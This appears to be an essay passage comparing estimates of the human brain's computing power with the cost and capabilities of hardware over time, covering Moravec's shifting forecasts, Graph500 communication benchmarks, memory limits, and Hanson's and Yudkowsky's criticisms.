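Physics offers a rough upper limit. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature. A brain that runs on 20 watts can therefore erase at most

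20 / (3 × 10^-21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bits per second.

An operation that turns two 8-bit numbers into one erases about 8 bits, so the brain could do at most about 10^21 such operations per second. The real figure is probably far lower, because Carlsmith quotes an estimate that synapses and cells use 100,000 to 100 million times the minimum energy. The limit isn't strict, since a machine can in principle do long calculations while erasing very little. Even so, Carlsmith gives a less than 10% chance that matching a brain takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s.

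The table lists the main estimates, including one that the research group AI Impacts (2015) based on the rate at which the brain passes messages.

| Estimate | Starting point | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1989 | Retina, scaled up 10,000 times | 10^13 |
| Moravec, 1998 | Retina, scaled up 100,000 times | 10^14 |
| Sandberg, 1998 | Spikes between columns | 10^16 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Connections between neurons | 2 × 10^16 |
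| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Emulation at different levels of detail | 10^15 to 10^43 |
| AI Impacts, 2015 | Messages between neurons | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | Spikes at synapses, firing and learning | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | Networks that recognise objects | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | Networks that imitate the retina | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | Energy limit | At most about 10^21 |

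### Same total, different machine

None of these totals accounts for how fast data can move or how many operations must be done one after another. Two machines with the same total can therefore differ enormously in how much they get done in a second.

Moravec's ratings of computing power depend heavily on the task. He rates Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS for chess but only 1,000 for anything else. He rates a human brain at 100 million MIPS for seeing, moving and thinking like a human, but at less than a millionth of a MIPS, or under one instruction per second, for imitating a computer by working through its instructions.

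Carlsmith assumes that a machine has enough memory and bandwidth to keep its arithmetic units busy, and warns that the estimates can't show whether a particular computer could match a brain. NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra, for example, can do 2.5 × 10^15 16-bit operations per second, more than twice the 10^15 that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough. But storing one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses would fill the memory of about 350 of these chips. And if a chip has to fetch a new byte for every operation, it can do only about 8 × 10^12 per second, less than even Moravec's 1989 estimate.

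The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a network the size of a human brain. Storing the strengths of all its synapses would have taken 10,000 terabytes, more memory than he had, so his program recomputed the network's wiring at every time step.

Sandberg and Bostrom noticed that computer memory capacity was growing much faster than the speed of reading it, so reading all of it once took longer and longer. They suggested this might force builders of brain emulations to use many processors, each with its own memory, instead of a few powerful ones. That would be a reason to copy the brain's layout even though electronic parts are much faster than neurons.

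Whether operations must run in sequence matters as much as how many there are. At 5 milliseconds per response, a brain can fit only 200 neuron responses in a row into a second, however many neurons are active. Suppose a brain does 10^14 operations per second, as many as 50,000 processors that each do one operation per tick at 2 gigahertz. One of those processors needs only half a millisecond for a million steps that each depend on the one before, even with the other 49,999 idle. A chain of neurons that did one step per response would need 83 minutes.

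The brain has the advantage in recognising a picture, which takes few steps in a row but a great deal of communication. The 50,000 processors might spend most of their time waiting for one another's results, as the Connection Machine did when Moravec tried to run his mapping program on it. A single processor that could do 10^14 operations per second, with memory to match, would be good at both jobs, because it could simulate all the neurons in turn. Nobody can build such a processor, but matching a brain doesn't require one. A parallel machine only has to finish each round of neuron responses within about 5 milliseconds. Its processors are easily fast enough, so the harder part is delivering trillions of messages to the right places in time.

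## When does affordable hardware match a brain?

Since January 2025, a graphics card with a list price of $2,000 has been able to do as many arithmetic operations per second as Moravec thought a brain needed. But renting enough GPUs costs about $2,500 an hour to match the brain's memory, and between $700 and $26,000 to match the message traffic between its neurons.

### Moravec's moving date

In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) lists how his forecasts changed. In 1974 he put the brain at about 10^12 operations per second. Intel had started selling single-chip processors, and he thought a project as large as the Apollo moon programme could connect a million of them within ten years for a few billion dollars. Colleagues thought his estimate horribly pessimistic because their own computers were a million times slower. His adviser John McCarthy, a founder of AI, thought existing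 computers were fast enough and the field needed theoretical breakthroughs.

By 1978 Moravec expected a million dollars to buy computers that matched a brain, again in about ten years. He had plotted the price of transistors, which had fallen about tenfold every five years. He expected a hundredfold fall in the next five, because manufacturers were starting to put processors in stoves, washing machines and cars. Prices had plunged similarly when transistor radios and pocket calculators opened mass markets. After a further tenfold fall, the billion dollars' worth of small computers needed to match a brain would cost a million by 1988.

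Computing power per dollar reached the level Moravec had forecast for 1988 about twelve years late. By his own later figures, a personal computer with 1 MIPS still cost $1,000 in 1990. At that rate, a million dollars bought about 1,000 MIPS, roughly a thousandth of his forecast. A $1,000 computer reached 1,000 MIPS only around 2000.

His next forecast was much better. In the book *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec raised his estimate of the brain's speed to 10^13 operations per second. He predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer would reach it by 2030. Virginia Tech exceeded that speed in 2004 with 1,100 Macintosh computers that cost about $6 million. NVIDIA's GeForce GTX 1080 Ti, a gaming card, exceeded it in 2017 for $699.

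In 1998 Moravec raised his estimate of the brain's computing power to 10^14 instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS. He kept the price at $1,000 and predicted that hardware would match the brain in the 2020s. By 2009 he thought prices had been falling more slowly since 1990. A home computer then had about 10,000 MIPS, and Grace quotes him as allowing another 20 or 30 years to reach 100 million, which means 2029 to 2039. Grace saw no sign of this slowdown in the prices of 2015.

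### Kurzweil, Hall and Minsky

Kurzweil set a harder target in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations per second and expected a $1,000 machine to match it by 2019.

In 2007, J. Storrs Hall averaged two of Moravec's estimates to get 10^13.5, or about 3.2 × 10^13, operations per second. He assumed that computers at a given price get about 300 times faster each decade, and expected a $1,000 machine of that speed in about 2020. In a 2009 postscript published by the Foresight Institute, Hall wrote that he had not accounted for graphics cards, which already did about 2 × 10^12 operations per second for $500. Sixteen of them would have reached his target for $8,000, if a program could use them all fully. His original date was almost exactly right for a single card, since the GeForce RTX 3080, which NVIDIA released in September 2020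 at $699, came within 6% of the target.

Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI, kept insisting that computers were already fast enough, so Hall assigned him a far lower estimate of 10^11 operations per second, the speed of a top-end PC in 2007. By that estimate, affordable hardware matched a brain nearly twenty years ago and only the software was missing.

Minsky's figure is less absurd than it sounds. DeepSeek-V3, a language model from 2024, uses 37 billion weights for each token, which takes about 74 billion operations. A computer with enough memory that performs 10^11 operations per second could therefore run it at a little over one token per second. But training the model took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which would take the same computer about a million years.

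The table compares these forecasts with the list prices of actual hardware.

| Forecast | Operations per second | Price | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1978 | About 10^12 | $1 million | About 1988 | About 2000 |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | $10 million | Before 2010 | 2004 |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | $1,000 | By 2030 | 2017 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | $1,000 | 2020s | 2018 with 16-bit numbers; 2025 with 32-bit numbers, after inflation |
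| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10^16 | $1,000 | 2019 | Not yet |
| Hall, 2007 | 3.2 × 10^13 | $1,000 | About 2020 | 2020, within 6% |
| Moravec, 2009 | 10^14 | Home computer | 2029–2039 | As for 1998 |

### Which operations count?

The outcome of Moravec's 1998 forecast depends on numerical precision, because graphics cards work faster with less precise numbers. The GeForce RTX 2080 Ti, released in September 2018 at a list price of $999, could do about 1.1 × 10^14 operations per second with 16-bit numbers on its Tensor Cores. The first gaming card to exceed 10^14 operations per second in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic was the RTX 5090, released in January 2025. Its list price of $1,999 is about $1,000 in 1998 dollars, although shops have often charged much more.

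Affordable hardware still hasn't reached the speed Kurzweil expected for 2019. The RTX 5090 falls short by a factor of about 190 in 32-bit arithmetic. Its highest advertised rating, for 4-bit numbers with half the multiplications skipped, is only a sixth of Kurzweil's figure.

All these figures are peak ratings for arithmetic, whereas Moravec took his MIPS from benchmarks that also tested memory and other parts of an ordinary computer. A desktop processor with 16 cores, each completing four instructions per tick at 6 gigahertz, delivers 384,000 MIPS, which is about 260 times too slow to match his estimate for the brain. His forecast came true on time only for programs that can use thousands of arithmetic units at once. Neural networks can, but his own robot mapping program ran badly on the Connection Machine, and a similar program might gain far less from a graphics card than its peak rating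 would imply.

### What price is affordable?

Grace thought Moravec's $1,000 limit was oddly strict. A $1,000 machine that lasts three years and works 40 hours a week costs 16 cents an hour. A company that pays people $50 an hour could afford about a million dollars for a computer that did the same work day and night for three years. Grace estimated that the price of computing was falling tenfold every four years, so raising the limit from $1,000 to a million dollars brings the date forward by about twelve years.

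By Moravec's 1998 estimate, affordable hardware already matched a brain by 2015. Grace calculated that this much computing power cost about $3 an hour that year, and that it had become cheaper than a worker paid $100 an hour in about 2009. No machine in either year could replace such a worker in general, so either Moravec's estimate was too low or affordable computing power was not enough.

Hourly prices are now easier to find because many companies rent out GPUs. Prices vary with the supplier and the contract, but suppose an H100 costs $2 an hour. The chip does at most about 10^15 16-bit operations per second, so Moravec's 10^14 would cost about 20 cents an hour. The 10^15 that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough would cost $2, and the top of his main range, 10^17, would cost $200.

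Simulating every spike in a brain takes about 10^18 operations per second, according to Sandberg and Bostrom. Grace's trend implied that this would cost $100 an hour by 2027. At $2 an hour per H100, it costs about $2,000 an hour, even using the H100's speed on low-precision numbers. Sandberg and Bostrom expected a million dollars to buy this much computing in 2019 if prices kept falling at the usual rate for supercomputers, or in 2042 if they fell at the rate for ordinary computers. Today a million dollars buys 500 RTX 5090s at list price, which together perform about 5 × 10^16 operations per second, a twentieth of the target. The first date was therefore too early, and the second may be too late.

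### Memory

Moravec expected memory to grow along with speed. Under his rule of one megabyte per MIPS, a computer takes about a second to run through its memory once. He thought customers kept the ratio steady by choosing whether to spend their next dollar on speed or memory. The 1984 Macintosh, with half a MIPS and an eighth of a megabyte, seemed very fast but could run only small programs. The last model with the same speed had four megabytes and was intolerably slow.

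By this rule, a brain with 100 million MIPS should have 100 terabytes of memory, which is also what Moravec got by counting synapses. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so matching that would mean renting 1,250 of them, for $2,500 an hour. Buying the same memory in gaming cards would take 3,125 RTX 5090s, with 32 gigabytes each, and cost over $6 million at list price. Demand from AI data centres has made memory scarce and expensive in 2026.

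GPUs have far less memory for their speed than Moravec's rule requires. At one megabyte per MIPS, a chip as fast as the H100 would have 1,000 terabytes of memory, 12,500 times what the H100 has. Moravec mentioned exceptions, including video processors, which had many MIPS per megabyte. GPUs began as video processors, and they can work with little memory when they use each number many times.

Hard disks are much cheaper. Five 20-terabyte disks would hold the brain's 100 terabytes for a few thousand dollars at most, but reading them from end to end takes about a day. A brain uses the strength of a synapse whenever a spike arrives at it, so a machine that imitates a brain needs fast access to most of this memory.

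### Communication

In 2015 AI Impacts tried a third way to compare brains with computers. Its *Brain performance in TEPS* uses traversed edges per second, a measure of how fast a computer passes messages through a large network. The Graph500 benchmark builds a random network of nodes joined by links, or edges. Starting from one node, the computer finds all its neighbours, then all of theirs, and so on. Its score is the number of edges divided by the time taken. The task involves little arithmetic, so the score depends mainly on how fast the machine can move data.

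A spike that crosses a synapse is roughly like a message that crosses an edge. AI Impacts therefore multiplied the number of synapses by the average firing rate:

(1.8 to 3.2) × 10^14 synapses × 0.1 to 2 spikes/s = 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS.

The researchers liked this measure because it avoids the question of how many computer operations a synapse is worth. The best computer of the time, Sequoia in California, reached 0.24 × 10^14 TEPS, just inside the brain's range. A billion TEPS cost about 26 cents an hour, so matching a brain would cost between $4,700 and $170,000 an hour. AI Impacts guessed that prices would fall tenfold every four years, bringing the cost below $100 an hour within 7 to 14 years, between 2022 and 2029.

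The record is now much higher. NVIDIA reported 410 trillion TEPS in November 2025, from 8,192 H100s in a data centre in Dallas. JST, Japan's science and technology agency, reported that Japan came second on that month's Graph500 list. Japan's supercomputer Fugaku had led the previous list with 204 trillion TEPS. The November 2025 list was still the latest on Graph500's website in June 2026.

At $2 each, the 8,192 GPUs cost $16,384 an hour. If the cost grows in proportion to the score, a brain costs

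(18 to 640) / 410 × $16,384 ≈ $700 to $26,000 an hour.

The price of communication has fallen about 6.5-fold since 2015, whereas AI Impacts' trend would have cut it about 400-fold. Even the low estimate is still seven times the $100 the trend predicted for 2022. The price of arithmetic fell much more, by about 50-fold from Grace's 2015 figure to the H100's. But the two communication prices come from different kinds of machine, and owners of record-breaking computers aim for the highest score rather than the lowest price.

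Software accounts for part of the cost too. On the June 2025 Graph500 list, a Dallas cluster of H100s reached 127 trillion TEPS on 512 nodes, or about 31 billion per GPU at eight GPUs per node. Five months later, the record run reached about 50 billion per GPU with the same type of chip, so better software may lower today's cost without new hardware.

### How loose is the comparison?

The benchmark's network differs from a brain's. NVIDIA's record run used 2.2 trillion nodes and 35 trillion edges. A brain has far fewer nodes (about 100 billion neurons) but five to nine times as many edges. The benchmark's edges connect nodes at random, whereas most of a brain's are short, which should make the brain's messages easier to deliver.

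Other differences make a brain harder to match. Many of the leading benchmark programs skip edges to nodes they have already reached, although the score still counts those edges. But a brain simulation must deliver a spike to every synapse where it would have an effect. A spike may also carry more information than a message in the benchmark, because its exact timing can matter. One researcher at AI Impacts expected this to change the estimate by less than a factor of two.

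The score also depends heavily on the size of the network. Graph500's *November 2025 Green* (2025) ranks machines by energy use, and the winner, a single computer with 64 cores, reaches 1.8 trillion TEPS on 83 watts. The network in that test has only 67 million nodes, about a 1,500th of the number of neurons in a brain, so it fits in one machine's memory. Ten times that score would match the low estimate for a brain, and ten such machines would use less power than a kettle, but connecting them would bring back the delays that the small test avoids.

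Memory may set the limit before communication does. To send a spike to the right place, a simulation normally needs a list of which neurons connect to which. Each entry needs about five bytes to identify one of 100 billion neurons, so the list takes up 900 to 1,600 terabytes. The 8,192 H100s in the record run have 655 terabytes of memory in total. They could pass messages fast enough to match most of the estimated range for the brain, but they could not store the list without compressing it.

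| Measure | Amount in a brain | H100s needed | Cost per hour at $2 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (Moravec) | 10^14 operations/s | A tenth of one | $0.20 |
| Memory (Moravec) | 100 terabytes | 1,250 | $2,500 |
| Communication, low (AI Impacts) | 1.8 × 10^13 TEPS | About 360 | About $700 |
| Communication, high (AI Impacts) | 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS | About 12,800 | About $26,000 |

The same GPUs supply all three, so a machine that matched the brain on every row would cost only as much as the most expensive row, between $2,500 and $26,000 an hour.

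### Did AI lack computing or knowledge?

Moravec cared about these prices because he believed AI progressed only as fast as researchers' computers improved. He observed that computers became 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, while those that ran AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS. Funding had shrunk and more groups shared it, so researchers bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. After 1990 their computers doubled in speed every year, and robots began to drive across the country.

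In the 1998 exchange, Hanson asked which computers determined how fast AI progressed. If progress depended on the typical researcher's computer, firing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers could speed it up. If it depended on the most powerful computer that any researcher could use, Moravec had to show that nobody in AI had used anything much faster than 1 MIPS.

Moravec answered with a simple model in which a thousand researchers each have a 100-MIPS computer, the price of computing halves every year, and human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS. Their computers must become a million times faster, which takes 20 years. If half the researchers lose their jobs and the others get computers twice as fast, the hardware is ready in year 19. If only ten remain, each with a supercomputer that costs $10 million a year, it is ready in year 14. But Moravec doubted that ten people could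 try enough ideas in that time, because discoveries depend on luck, which requires "having enough lottery tickets".

Hanson replied that Moravec's model left out how the number of discoveries depends on people and computers. If extra researchers never got in each other's way, the best plan would be to stop all research immediately and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough. The model therefore needed a reason why research takes time as well as computing.

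Hanson also objected that many AI researchers worked on problems where programs seemed to know too little, and faster hardware gave no obvious way to fix that. These researchers had avoided the fields that had improved with hardware, such as chess and speech recognition, because those fields looked limited by computing. Moravec agreed that intelligence would need terabytes of knowledge, but still thought computing was the main limit. Włodzisław Duch, a Polish researcher in computational intelligence, sided more with Hanson. He recalled that Japan's Fifth Generation project had promised machines that drew very many logical inferences per second, and that little had come of it.

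Language models have since acquired much of this knowledge through computing, by training on text. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 60 terabytes of text at four bytes per token. The researchers Hanson described had expected to write that knowledge down as rules for a machine, which turned out to be unnecessary. But billions of people had to write the text and put it online, and most of it did not exist in 1998. A supercomputer delivered to an AI laboratory that year would have had much less text to train on.

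### Who would pay for a supercomputer?

The largest supercomputers of 1998 could do a few million MIPS, within a factor of a hundred of Moravec's target. He thought nobody would use them for AI because they cost tens of millions of dollars, scientists needed them for physical simulations, and there was no point in using one to produce a single artificial human when millions of real ones were available.

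David Villa, another commentator, disagreed. He argued that $20 million would be a small price to prove that human-level AI was possible, given what governments spent on testing theories of particle physics. And if $20 million brought a machine close to human level, $30 million or $40 million might take it beyond that level, and it could then help design cheaper and better machines. Moravec replied that the real cost would be at least hundreds of millions, and that too few people believed it would pay off. He compared AI to atomic physics before the Second World War, an odd interest that had little support until the atomic bomb. Since computers were getting cheaper so fast, he preferred "hacking patiently towards AI around 2020" to campaigning for a crash programme.

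Companies have since spent far more than Villa proposed. The largest training run with a public estimate, for GPT-6 Astra, took about 9.4 × 10^26 operations. On H100s running at 40% of peak speed, this would take about 650 million GPU-hours and cost $1.3 billion at $2 an hour. OpenAI may have paid less by using newer chips, but the figure leaves out salaries, failed experiments and the computing needed to serve customers.

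AI now competes with science for hardware. *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Shilov, 2026) reports that AI data centres are absorbing new hardware, while traditional supercomputers have become a lower priority. Only 27 of the 500 systems on the November 2026 list of the fastest supercomputers were new, the fewest since the list began in 1993. The leader, China's LineShine, does 2.2 × 10^18 operations per second (TOP500, 2026), which is 22,000 times Moravec's figure for a brain. Experts cited in Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) thought LineShine's lead might reflect China's wish to prove that it can build such machines alone, and might be a weaker sign of the country's position in AI.

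*全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026) quotes an Epoch AI estimate that the world's AI chips have the combined computing power of more than 15 million H100s. On Moravec's estimate, that is enough processing power for 150 million brains, but at 80 gigabytes per H100, the chips have enough memory for only about 12,000.

Moravec's argument about cost compared the price of a supercomputer with the price of one person, which overlooked a point he made in the same 1998 paper. A company can train a program once on a big machine and copy the result to any number of small ones. Moravec expected the factory's computer to be perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's. If a robot's computer did 10^14 operations per second, the factory's would do about 3 × 10^24 in a year, almost exactly what it took to train DeepSeek-V3. Training GPT-6 Astra would have taken it 300 years. A company can justify that expense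 because millions of customers share it.

### Yudkowsky's criticism

In 2021 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued against predicting when AI will arrive by comparing computers with brains. In his view, the date depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing a mind requires at a given level of that knowledge. Moravec had a good graph of the first but almost no information about the other two, and getting the first right is little help in predicting when AI will arrive.

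Yudkowsky compared the argument to one about energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast human-level AI for the year computers could draw 20 watts, because computers use energy differently from brains. They also use operations differently. Fast processors can run long chains of steps that neurons are too slow for, so Yudkowsky was confident that a builder who understood intelligence well enough could match a human mind with fewer operations than a brain performs.

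Some readers thought Yudkowsky was unfair to Moravec because he treated 2010, the date for a $10 million supercomputer, as a forecast of human-level AI. *Mind Children* gave 2030 for the cheap machines that Moravec expected to matter. Others asked which forecasting method had done better, since forecasts based on brain computing had at least pointed to the 2020s, when AI improved enormously, while many researchers in 1998 expected human-level AI to take centuries.

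Moravec predicted the right decade, but his reasoning about how progress would happen was wrong. He expected it to follow the power of the $1,000 computer, but the models that made the difference came from clusters that cost millions and later billions of dollars. He underestimated both how much computing it would take to create such models and how much companies would pay for it, and the two errors partly cancelled out.

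Current models also support Yudkowsky's point that machines need different resources from brains. At one byte per weight, DeepSeek-V3 takes up about 0.7 terabytes, less than 1% of Moravec's estimate of a brain's memory, and fits on three Blackwell Ultra chips. It can write programs and answer questions about far more subjects than any one person knows, although it has no body to control and its weights stay fixed after training. Yet training it took about 50 times as many operations as a brain would perform in 20 years at Moravec's rate, and training GPT-6 Astra took about 15,000 times as many.
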